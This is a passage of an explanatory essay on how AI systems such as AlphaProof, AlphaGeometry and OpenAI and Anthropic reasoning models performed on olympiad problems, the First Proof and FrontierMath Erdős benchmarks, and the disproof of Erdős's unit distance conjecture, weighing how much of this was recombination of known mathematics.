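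This practice makes the line between training and solving less clear. While trying to solve a problem, the system trains on its own proofs of variants of that problem. If an easier variant leads to the solution, the final proof depends on something the system learned during the attempt. The procedure resembles a mathematician working through special cases, but on a much larger scale, with hundreds of thousands of variants.

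The results below are for 258 past olympiad problems outside geometry. The amounts of computing are averages per problem, and a TPU is Google's specialised AI processor.

| Method | Computing per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

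Hubert and colleagues present the last two rows as a gain beyond what search alone achieved, but 500 TPU-days is a thousand times as much computing as 12 TPU-hours. Tree search had gained about 4.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing, and training on variants then gained about 4.9 for each further tenfold increase. Search might have levelled off with that much computing, in which case most of the later gain came from the variants. But these four figures alone do not show that learning from variants was much better than searching for longer.

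### The 2024 olympiad

The July 2024 contest was a cleaner test because the team stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the organisers released the six questions. Experts then translated the five non-geometry questions into Lean by hand. One combinatorics question was so awkward to formalize that they had not succeeded by the end of the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalized the three questions that AlphaProof solved.

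AlphaProof solved both algebra questions and the number theory question. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry question, and neither system solved the two combinatorics questions. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that Gowers and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave full marks to all four solutions. The total was 28 points out of 42, one short of the gold medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

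The systems' score was comparable with a silver medallist's, but they worked under different conditions. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaGeometry 2 needed 19 seconds once it had the formal statement, while each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem.

AlphaProof's hardest success was problem 6, which only five contestants solved. It concerns functions $f$ on the rational numbers such that, for every $x$ and $y$, at least one of these equations holds:

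$$f(x+f(y)) = f(x)+y \quad\text{or}\quad f(f(x)+y) = x+f(y).$$

The question is how many different values $f(r)+f(-r)$ can take for a single function. The answer is at most two. Part of the difficulty is to find a function that reaches two, since simple ones such as $f(x)=x$ give only zero. One that works is $f(x) = 2\lceil x\rceil - x$, where $\lceil x\rceil$ means $x$ rounded up to a whole number. Then

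$$f(r)+f(-r) = 2\lceil r\rceil + 2\lceil -r\rceil,$$

which is 0 when $r$ is a whole number and 2 otherwise. A solver must also prove that no such function gives a third value.

For questions that asked for an answer, AlphaProof relied on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model trained on human text, to propose candidates. Gemini proposed 500 for each question, and the correct one was always among them, which narrowed the task before the proof search began. AlphaProof then quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

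In the geometry question, AlphaGeometry 2 added a point $E$ on a line through one corner of the triangle, chosen to make a right angle. This created several pairs of similar triangles that let the engine finish the proof. HAGeo later solved the same question in under 20 seconds without a neural network. HAGeo does not learn from examples, so it had not memorised the published solution. Its success suggests that this construction was fairly easy to find by search.

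Retrieval is a very poor explanation for how AlphaProof solved the three questions. Lean proofs of them could not have been in its training data, and there is no sign that anyone had published solutions in any form. The solutions were not historically new, because the people who set the questions already had their own. AlphaProof's solutions probably combined standard techniques, as olympiad solutions usually do, but the system had to find the combination.

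### What people supplied

The two systems depended on people in different ways:

| Ingredient | AlphaGeometry | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and definitions | Human | Human |
| General text | None | 300 billion tokens, including human mathematics |
| Practice statements | Random diagrams | Mostly machine translations of human problems, then variants written by machine |
| Proofs it learned from | All from the deduction engine | Mostly its own, with some from Mathlib |
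| Search method | Designed by people | Designed by people |
| Formal versions of the test questions | Human | Human |

According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026), thousands of people have contributed to Mathlib over the years, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recruited a couple of hundred undergraduates a year to help formalize the undergraduate curriculum. AlphaProof could cite any theorem in the library without rediscovering it, and its developers added about 100 elementary results.

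AlphaProof also benefited from people's choice of problems. A problem that someone has set for students usually has a solution of reasonable length and teaches a useful technique. A million such problems therefore contain a good deal of information about which statements are worth attempting, even without their solutions. AlphaGeometry learned useful constructions without that information, but in a subject where a fixed list of rules can settle many of the questions.

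### The "era of experience"

David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience, including their own attempts at problems. Silver led the development of AlphaZero and co-authored the AlphaProof study, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes their claim that knowledge extracted from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" in mathematics, coding and science.

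They argue that imitating people can make a system as good as people are, but gives it little help in going further. A system that acts and gets feedback can discover that an attempt works even if nobody has tried it before. As it improves, it can attempt harder tasks, so its supply of useful examples grows with its ability. At a 2025 talk that Physics World covered, Silver said the deepest question for AI is "how it can learn for itself to solve problems".

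The argument has roots in Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson". According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton argued that the biggest advances have come from machines that use a lot of computing and little built-in knowledge, and that these have eventually outperformed attempts to program human intuition.

Mathematics is a favourable case for this view because Lean can check a proof without human judgment. If a proof is valid, AlphaProof can learn from it whether or not any person would have thought of it. On the strongest reading, the system starts from human data, but that data does not limit what it can prove. AlphaProof improved during practice when most of its examples came from its own proofs, which supports that reading.

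The geometry results support Sutton's bitter lesson less neatly. HAGeo beat the original AlphaGeometry by using hand-written preferences, the opposite of what Sutton would have expected. AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30 problems with more data and computing, which does fit the lesson, but people had also given it a better engine and a richer language.

Liu's objection that such systems search a narrow space fixed in advance also applies here. AlphaProof learned from experience which proof steps work, but people had already chosen the definitions and the goal. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) makes the related point that the growth of this whole family of systems depended heavily on reliable symbolic checkers. An agent that invented its own mathematics would also need feedback on which definitions are fruitful and which theorems are worth proving. Lean cannot supply that feedback, and human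 judgment is the obvious source.

The claim that human data is nearly exhausted also looks premature for olympiad mathematics. A year after AlphaProof reached silver-medal level, models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language reached gold. These models rely heavily on human writing, but they can also learn from practice, so their success does not show that imitation was enough.

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaProof's successes came in competition mathematics, which uses a known, fixed set of concepts, whereas research also requires adding new ones. Even in competition problems, performance varied widely by subject. With training on variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of past olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, where the translator was also weakest.

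AlphaProof would not qualify for Sarnak's AlphaZero Test either, since the test allows no outside theory and AlphaProof starts with Mathlib. AlphaGeometry comes closer to meeting that condition, but its engine's rules confine it to one small part of mathematics.

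## Solving problems never published: olympiad gold and First Proof

AlphaProof's main training ended before the 2024 olympiad questions came out, so it could not have learned their solutions. Other tests use problems with unpublished solutions for the same reason. A model is very unlikely to retrieve a complete answer to such a problem, but the problem may still be of a familiar kind. Olympiad committees want questions that a talented teenager can solve in about an hour and a half with school-level tools. Past papers, training notes and forum threads describe the tricks that tend to work, so a new question may differ from familiar ones only in its details.

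Also, unlike an open problem, a test problem is one that somebody has already solved, usually in a few pages, so the solver can rule out approaches that would need a whole new theory.

Unpublished problems also have a practical drawback because few people have checked them. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of hard mathematical questions with definite answers. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a human review of its 350 problems found errors in 42%. Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12.

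### The 2025 olympiad

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six olympiad problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, exactly the gold-medal threshold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, whereas AlphaProof had needed Lean and two to three days per solution the year before. Liu points out that the olympiad certified only Google DeepMind's score, while former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs.

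Both models missed question 6. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The minimum is 2,112 tiles. The obvious arrangement, which leaves a diagonal uncovered, uses 4,048 tiles in two staircases of 2,024 each.

In a four-by-four grid, placing the holes along the diagonal takes six tiles, but five are enough if the holes are in column 2 of the first row, column 4 of the second, column 1 of the third and column 3 of the fourth. A two-by-two tile then covers the middle, and four tiles of two squares each fit around it like a pinwheel. When the side of the grid is a square number $n = k^2$, the minimum number of tiles is $n + 2k - 3$, which gives 5 for $k=2$ and 2,112 for $k=45$.

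Both models may have failed here because the solver has to abandon a tidy pattern that looks optimal, invent a less obvious one and then prove that nothing beats it, though the scores alone don't show this. A model that tries to prove that 4,048 is the minimum is trying to prove a false statement. Very few human contestants solved the question either. It is in combinatorics, as were the two questions that AlphaProof failed to solve in 2024.

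By 2026, a system with a published training recipe could reach gold. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes a system built on Nemotron, a family of models from the chip company Nvidia, that took part officially in that year's contest. Official graders gave its proofs 30 points, one above the gold threshold. Four proofs earned full marks, and the system had accepted all four within 76 minutes. The other two submissions earned two points in total. The score is lower than the 35 of 2025, but the questions were different, so the scores are weak evidence of which system was stronger.

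### Problems from mathematicians' own research

Research problems do not follow a syllabus, so solving them is better evidence of generalisation. The First Proof project collects problems that mathematicians have solved in their own work but not yet published. It tests only the last stage of research, which is finding a proof once the question and the concepts needed to state it are in place (*First Proof*, 2026).

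Eleven mathematicians released the first batch of ten problems in February 2026. They posted encrypted copies of their own solutions, each at most five pages long, and gave anyone a week to try the problems. Liu reports that an internal OpenAI model produced about five correct solutions, while a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia. But the organisers did not control how much help the systems received. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, people chose the best of a few attempts at some of the problems.

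For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that they asked contributors to keep their problems away from AI systems unless the provider had agreed to store no data. Contributors also had to write down in advance what was new in their solution and how long it had taken them. Preliminary tests on several models led the organisers to drop two candidate problems because published results nearly settled them. The same models, with a 30-minute limit, solved none of the remaining ten.

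Four systems then had 24 hours and a single attempt at each problem, with no help from people. Thirty experts refereed the 39 anonymous solutions much as they would for a journal. A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
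| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil gave no answer to problem 6 because of a technical failure, and the organisers think it would plausibly have passed that problem too. Momus also had technical difficulties, so it could probably have scored higher.

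A third batch followed in October, with ten new problems whose human solutions ran to at most 12 pages. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra, had solved nine of them. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, for $36 in total. The other three systems solved four, three and none, and every problem was solved by at least one system. Jiang and colleagues warn against combining the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that three of the five systems could also search the web. Searching could have turned up papers close to the solutions, though not the solutions themselves.

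### How much depended on nearby papers

Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the systems in the second batch tended to do best when a problem resembled published results. Their main example is problem 2, from the geometer Richard Schwartz, which is a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands, strips of paper whose ends are joined after a half twist. In a 2025 paper, Schwartz proved that a strip of width 1 must be longer than $\sqrt{3}$ to form such a band, which settled a conjecture from 1977. The First Proof version replaces the paper with triangles that shrink along one edge and stretch along the other two, so quoting his theorem isn't enough to solve it. Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

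Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's proof to the new setting. Two of the solutions didn't cite his paper, and the third cited it only as background to a different part of the argument. ProofCouncil's solution followed some of his passages line by line, and two of the solutions reused his labels B, T, D and H. These solutions are examples of the uncredited translation that Porto describes. The shared labels make the evidence of copying much stronger here than for most of the Erdős problems.

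The systems still had to adapt the proof to maps that Schwartz's paper did not cover. ProofCouncil also surprised the referees with an example built from six triangles. The lower-bound part of these solutions is best described as a known method applied to a new instance, with heavy, unacknowledged borrowing.

Systems sometimes failed even when a closely related paper existed. Problem 10 concerns certain algebras of operators, and its human solution adapts an argument that one of its authors had already published for groups. No system passed, and the two with a workable strategy did not prove the central technical steps. On problem 4, from Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited one of Guth's earlier papers for a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem.

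Problem 3 shows how a system can come close to a useful connection and miss it. Suppose some coins each land heads with probability $p$ and have weights that add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of $p$ for which the total weight of the heads is at least $p$ with probability at least $p$, however the weights are chosen. The contributors' main idea was to link this to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which concerns how many subsets of a list of numbers have a nonnegative sum. A known partial result about that conjecture then proves the inequality for every $p$ up to $10^{-46}$.

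ProofCouncil derived a criterion that is a case of the same conjecture after a trivial rescaling, but it did not identify the connection. It still passed because it proved the inequality for other values of $p$, including a family that appeared to be new. A one-line hint naming the conjecture might have led it to the contributors' result as well.

With only ten problems, it is hard to separate a problem's difficulty from its distance from the literature. 王 (2026) reports in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese news article, that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, would not call the unsolved problems harder and thought they were just further from published work. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said the systems had missed a key clever idea in some, and had the right general approach to others but could not complete the details.

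### Counting the failures

First Proof fixes its problems in advance and publishes every result. Announcements of individual breakthroughs rarely do either. Tao writes that "successes are announced and failures are not", and Adamczewski and Bloom describe such successes as a numerator without a denominator. OpenAI said each of its ten results from August 2026 cost less than $2,000, but the software developer Willison (2026) noted in his blog that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. OpenAI's October release was more informative because the number of problems attempted, about 4,000, is public.

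One remedy is to pick problems at random. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, one per paper. OpenAI models attempted each conjecture up to three times, with a stronger model each time, and proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. The median attempt cost less than two dollars at every stage. When fresh copies of the models reviewed these 125 answers, 84% held up, which is about 105 of the 200 conjectures. No experts checked the answers, so 105 is an estimate of how many were right.

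Even the correct answers may involve little discovery. A language model classified roughly 60% of the counterexamples from the first two attempts as "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try, and the rest as standard constructions. Some violated an assumption that the conjecture's authors had probably forgotten to write down. One counterexample was a graph with a single point. The third attempt produced less routine counterexamples, but only six. Many of the conjectures were also only months old, so few people would have had time to try them.

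FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark of 68 open problems, has much harder problems. Bloom chose ones whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. In the main test, which allowed one attempt per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 for $218 and problem 126 for $247. At a success rate of about 3%, the expected cost of a solution is roughly $10,000.

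Further attempts with larger budgets raised the total to five of the 68, at a cost of more than $220,000. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but solved two others only once in three tries. It made 172 further attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none, so announcing only the five solutions would give a very different impression of the experiment.

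The 3% is also biased downward, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before writing it in Lean, especially if the argument uses standard theorems that Mathlib lacks. And since Bloom picked the problems for their difficulty, the figure is weak evidence of how a model would do on ordinary research questions.

### New problems and new methods

The second batch of First Proof contains good evidence that the systems can work beyond the problems in their training data. Problem 7 involves a geometric object, built from arcs joining pairs of letters in a word, whose definition appears to be new. The contributors spent two or three hours trying to prove that the object had a certain property before they found a counterexample. All four systems also found one. They could not have trained on an unpublished object, so they must have been able to apply standard topology to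 a new definition.

The result on problem 6 is harder to attribute to nearby papers. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four or five months on the work behind it and considered their argument rather novel and very different from the closest paper. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA system both gave essentially flawless solutions, and ChatGPT's followed the same general strategy as the human proof, which it could not have read. One referee remarked that the "conceptual underpinnings" were missing. The result is strong evidence against retrieval. Whether the shared strategy counts as a new method is less certain, because the contributors' opinion of their own novelty cannot replace a search of the literature.

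ProofCouncil's answer to problem 5 impressed the referees most. The problem's equation describes something like a randomly shaking string that gets an extra push wherever its height is exactly zero. The question is whether the string can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. Three specialists had needed four to five weeks to prove that it cannot, partly because the standard methods fail for such a concentrated push. ProofCouncil instead used a published tool, Khoa Lê's stochastic sewing lemma, to bound the effect of the push, then finished the proof with a classical argument. It also proved a stronger intermediate result than the specialists had. The route was new, but its main ingredients were known, so recombination is the natural grade.

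Success on unpublished problems therefore supports the claim that models can apply and combine known methods to solve problems they have not seen. It is much weaker evidence that they can invent methods, partly because a problem with a known solution of 8 or 12 pages rarely requires a new theory. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures, definitions or frameworks. In the random sample, Jenne and colleagues found that the models introduced very few definitions of their own.

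A solution to an open problem can be entirely new, and one of the five solutions from FrontierMath Erdős may contain something new. Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called perhaps his first serious problem, concerns sets of $n$ positive whole numbers in which all subsets have different sums. The powers of two from 1 to $2^{n-1}$ have this property, but other sets can have it with a smaller largest member. For example, the largest member of 3, 5, 6, 7 is 7, compared with 8 for 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best earlier construction had reduced that fraction to about 0.22, and GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small.

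The proof builds a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero and turns them into sets of numbers. Lean has confirmed that the proof is correct. To understand it, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which he found more natural. He and Adamczewski write that experts have not yet properly digested any of the five proofs.

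## Combining known ideas in a new way: the unit distance conjecture

Experts understood another AI disproof of an Erdős conjecture much sooner. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Alongside the announcement, nine mathematicians published a simplified proof and described where its ideas came from. Their account makes the proof a good test of the claim that AI only recombines existing mathematics.

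### Erdős's grid

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős did better by picking a longer distance that occurs more often in the grid, then shrinking the grid until that distance became 1.

The distances that occur most often in a square grid are square roots of numbers that are sums of two squares in many ways. Since $5 = 1^2 + 2^2$, moving one step along one axis and two along the other covers a distance of $\sqrt5$. There are 8 such moves, counting both orders and all signs. Since 65 equals both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$, it gives 16 moves, and 1,105 gives 32. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, about 15.3 million pairs are at distance $\sqrt{1{,}105}$, while just under 2 million are at distance 1.

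The count doubles each time because of how these numbers factor in the Gaussian integers, the numbers $a+bi$ with $a$ and $b$ whole and $i^2=-1$. There, $5=(2+i)(2-i)$ and $13=(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Taking one factor from each pair produces a point whose squared distance from zero is 65:

$$(2+i)(3+2i) = 4+7i, \qquad (2+i)(3-2i) = 8-i.$$

Each additional prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 adds another pair to choose from, so a product of $t$ different such primes can be written as a sum of two squares in $4\cdot 2^t$ ways.

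But each doubling requires a larger prime than the last, and the grid has to be large enough to contain the resulting distance. This limits $t$ to about $\log n/\log\log n$, so the grid gives roughly $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs, where the constant $c$ is about 0.69. Ignoring smaller terms, the exponent is about 1.13 when $n$ is $10^{100}$ and 1.09 when $n$ is $10^{1000}$, and it approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

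Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In the weaker form of his conjecture, the exponent must approach 1 as $n$ grows. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is much higher, at about $n^{4/3}$ pairs.

Most experts believed the conjecture. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, attributes this partly to a 2025 theorem that a similar bound holds for typical ways of measuring distance other than the usual one. Erdős offered $500 for a solution, and Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, thinks it is fair to say that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. In April 2026, Bloom included it in a list of ten leading Erdős problems, partly to answer people who had concluded from the early AI successes that all of Erdős's problems were trivial.

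### How the disproof works

OpenAI (2026) reports that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. The proof shows that, for some fixed $\delta > 0$, there are infinitely many $n$ for which $n$ points can have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs at distance 1. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one shot, and people later improved the exposition with Codex, another OpenAI system.

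The model started from Erdős's grid but replaced the whole numbers with a richer system. Suppose we also allow $\sqrt2$, so that the coordinates have the form $a+b\sqrt2$ with $a$ and $b$ whole. The number 17 is now a sum of two squares in a new way:

$$17 = 1^2+4^2 = 3^2+(2\sqrt2)^2.$$

The prime 17 splits into $5+2\sqrt2$ and $5-2\sqrt2$, and each of these splits into a further pair once we also allow $i$. This gives two independent choices of factor instead of one, so there are 16 ways instead of 8, counting orders and signs.

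The degree of a system is the number of whole numbers needed to specify one of its elements, so the numbers $a+b\sqrt2$ have degree 2. In a system of degree $f$, a suitable prime gives $f$ choices, so $t$ such primes give $tf$. The blog post *A digestion of unit distance constructions* has the same count. Erdős needed a new, larger prime for each extra choice. The model kept the same few primes and raised the degree, which gave it $2^{tf}$ combinations.

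The points also become harder to control, because even a small disk contains infinitely many numbers of the new system, most of them with a very large second version. For example, $7-5\sqrt2$ is about $-0.07$, but replacing $\sqrt2$ with $-\sqrt2$ gives its second version, $7+5\sqrt2$, which is about 14.1. The model kept only numbers whose versions all lie in a disk of fixed size. Geometrically, these numbers form a block of a regular lattice in $2f$ dimensions, projected onto the plane so that no two points coincide.

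In the systems the model chose, a number at distance 1 from zero in one version is at distance 1 from zero in all of them. Adding such a number to a point therefore moves the point by 1 in every version. If the original point was not too close to the edge of the block, the new point is also inside the block, and the two form a pair at distance 1.

The next difficulty is to turn combinations of factors into numbers. Factorization in these systems is not always unique, so mathematicians restore uniqueness with ideals, which behave like factors but may not correspond to any single number. The ideals fall into a finite number of classes, $h$. Since there are $2^{tf}$ combinations, at least $2^{tf}/h$ of them fall into the same class. Dividing one member of a class by another gives an actual number, and dividing that number by its mirror image gives one at distance 1 from zero.

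This requires number systems of higher and higher degree in which the chosen primes still split completely, $h$ does not grow too large and the lattice does not become too sparse. The discriminant measures the sparseness and also limits $h$. The discriminant usually grows too fast, but in 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of number systems in which it grows only exponentially with the degree.

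Their method describes the symmetries of a tower by generators and relations, and the tower is infinite if the number of relations is at most a quarter of the square of the number of generators. Requiring a prime to split adds a relation. Alon and colleagues give an example with 5 generators and at most 6 relations in which the prime 101 always splits. This is within the limit of $5^2/4 = 6.25$, so the tower is infinite.

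The block then contains at most $A^f$ points and at least $B^f$ pairs at distance 1, where $A$ and $B$ do not depend on $f$. Using enough primes makes $B$ larger than $A$. A block of $N$ points therefore has at least $N^{\log B/\log A}$ such pairs, and the exponent is a constant greater than 1.

The simplified proof uses powers of the single prime 101 and gets an exponent only slightly above 1, about $1 + 6\times10^{-38}$. Sawin (2026), in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, raised the exponent to 1.014 by sharpening every step.

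### What was already in print

Nearly every component of the proof has a clear source. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had sorted combinations of split primes into classes in the same way, following a suggestion by Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan. Ellenberg and Venkatesh were studying the classes themselves and needed only one number from the argument, while the unit distance proof needs a great many. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built Golod–Shafarevich towers in which infinitely many primes split. The model used a weaker version of their argument that controls only a finite number of primes.

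Alon and colleagues say the new ingredient is letting the degree of the number system go to infinity. Others had counted numbers at distance 1 from zero within a single fixed system while the primes and the grid grew, and Erdős's grid is the simplest case of this approach. The model's construction instead changes the system while keeping the primes and the size of the disk fixed.

Even this reversal resembles earlier work. Hendrik Lenstra had used infinite towers to construct error-correcting codes, and Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman had used them to pack spheres. Those problems involve many dimensions from the start, so a high-dimensional lattice is natural to try, whereas the unit distance problem is set in the plane. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, says that fixing the primes and varying the system is familiar in parts of number theory, but climbing a tower of systems is much less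 common.

If the parts are the lemmas and techniques that a specialist would name and cite, the result is a recombination. The reversal comes closest to being more than that, because it was new in this problem and the other components give nothing better than Erdős's grid without it.

### The model's published reasoning

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* gives some idea of how the model arrived at this combination. It first works out how many pairs at distance 1 the grid gives, then looks for a better construction. One attempt takes $d$ unit vectors in the plane and uses the sum of each subset as a point. This gives $n = 2^d$ points and about $\tfrac12 n\log_2 n$ pairs, far fewer than the grid. Another uses the corners of regular polygons and also falls short. A third uses powers of $(3+4i)/5$, which all lie at distance 1 from zero, but clearing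 the fractions leads back to the Gaussian integers.

Attempts to prove the conjecture do no better. For instance, the Guth–Katz theorem on distances gives a weaker upper bound than the one known since 1984. The document also considers number systems of fixed degree and concludes more than once that the grid is still the best known construction.

The change of direction comes from the observation that any best possible arrangement can have algebraic coordinates, meaning solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, but the degree of those equations may be enormous. The document first treats this as an obstacle, then suggests that the enormous degree may be "a source of possible counterexamples" and turns to number systems of higher degree. Shankar noticed that the model moved quickly through ideas from many areas until it reached the decisive one, then developed it methodically,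 and that a clear majority of its effort went into disproving the conjecture.

The model repeatedly took a known tool, calculated what it would give and moved on if that was not enough. This fits recombination well. It fits less well with vzocca's view in *A Discovery by Accident?* that the proof is a product of "truth-blind generation". Whatever the model understands, it spends most of the document working out why ideas fail, and those calculations narrowed the search.

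Smithsonian magazine points out that OpenAI published a rewritten summary instead of the model's original output. The summary may make the search look more orderly than it was, and outsiders can't tell how much it leaves out.

### How much of a hint an expert would need

When Gowers first heard about the result on a video call, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, while he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had found a counterexample.

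He then applied his idea of hint length to the proof and tried to write down the hints that would lead an expert to it. His list has three entries:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalize it.
3. Try number systems of increasing degree, but keep the primes bounded in size.

The first two hints are so generic that their codes would be very short, though the first deserves extra weight because it was surprising. Gowers admits that he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. The third hint came from Will Sawin, who thought it would help a lot but probably wouldn't reduce the rest to an exercise.

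Gowers concludes that the hints are fairly short in total. He compares them with those needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a closely related Erdős conjecture about how many different distances a set of points must have. That proof brought several surprising tools into the subject, and he guesses that its hints would be quite a bit longer, though he says he is "speculating wildly". He doesn't measure the hints for either proof in bits, so the comparison is an informed impression. Still, it reasonably describes what the model was good at, which was pursuing an unlikely statement for a long time with a very wide knowledge of existing tools.

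The third hint matters more than its length suggests, because a sensible calculation would lead an expert away from it. The improvement appears only when the disk stays fixed and the degree of the number system grows. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is instead to pick one richer number system and take larger and larger disks. The prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are, has a version for each of these systems, and the resulting counts give the same main estimate as the Gaussian integers every time. So an expert who tried a few systems would see no improvement from raising the degree and would have no reason to try a whole sequence of them.

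Jacob Tsimerman's experience supports this. Before the model found a counterexample, he had briefly looked for one himself, following Boris Alexeev's suggestion to use a changing family of number systems, but he kept their degree bounded. Increasing the degree occurred to him, but he calls it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. There are many ways to set up such a construction, depending on the size of the primes, the size of the disk and how much splitting to require. So Tsimerman, a leading number theorist, had the first two hints and part of the third, and still didn't find the proof. This suggests that the hints were less sufficient than they look in hindsight, though Tsimerman didn't spend long on the problem.

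### Whether people could have found it

Bloom lists four conditions that a mathematician would have had to meet:

- spend significant time on the problem;
- seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős believed it;
- think it worth exploring other number systems at length;
- know enough class field theory, the branch of number theory behind the towers, to see that existing results would finish the job.

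Each condition is unremarkable, but few people met all four. If one expert in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet them all. But people who know the number theory are less likely to work on discrete geometry, which makes the combination even rarer.

Melanie Matchett Wood, another number theorist, believes that experts like those who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample if someone had gathered them a month earlier, asked them to look for one, and had them spend as long on it as they later spent on the model's proof. She adds that without the model's proof there was no particular reason to assemble such a team or to look for a counterexample.

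Her view is plausible, but it assumes the imaginary team gets a lot of help. Asking the team for a counterexample supplies Gowers's first hint, and choosing experts in class field theory supplies part of the third. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the model's users gave it neither. Wood also points out that we cannot tell from this result how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof.

Shankar gives the model more credit than the others do. He calls the proof very "human" in style but extremely ingenious, and takes it as evidence that models can have original ideas and carry them through. Bloom was surprised by the result, but less so when he learned that it was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it generalized Erdős's own construction. He also thinks it adds less to the understanding of geometry than a proof of the conjecture probably would have, because it introduces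 no powerful new geometric tools.

These judgments are compatible because Shankar describes how the model connected the ideas, while Bloom describes what the finished proof contains. Both fit what Boden calls combinational creativity.

The model is very unlikely to have copied its answer. Nine specialists, several of them experts in the tools it used, knew of no earlier counterexample to the conjecture, which is one of the best-known problems in the field. The human writing in the model's training data would mostly have described the conjecture as probably true, but the model used methods from that writing to reach the opposite conclusion.

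### Weaker disproofs from Anthropic

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic employees said that their model Claude Mythos could also solve the problem. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, isolated copies of the model developed approaches, one copy summarized them, and further copies worked from the summary. They often took a different route from OpenAI's model. If the copies were properly isolated, this is evidence that OpenAI's result was not a lucky accident. But the people who chose the problem already knew that the conjecture was false, and a different route does not by itself show that the answer was as strong as OpenAI's.

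A disproof that Anthropic published, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, is weaker than OpenAI's. It gives at least

$$n^{1+c\,\log\log\log n/\log\log n}$$

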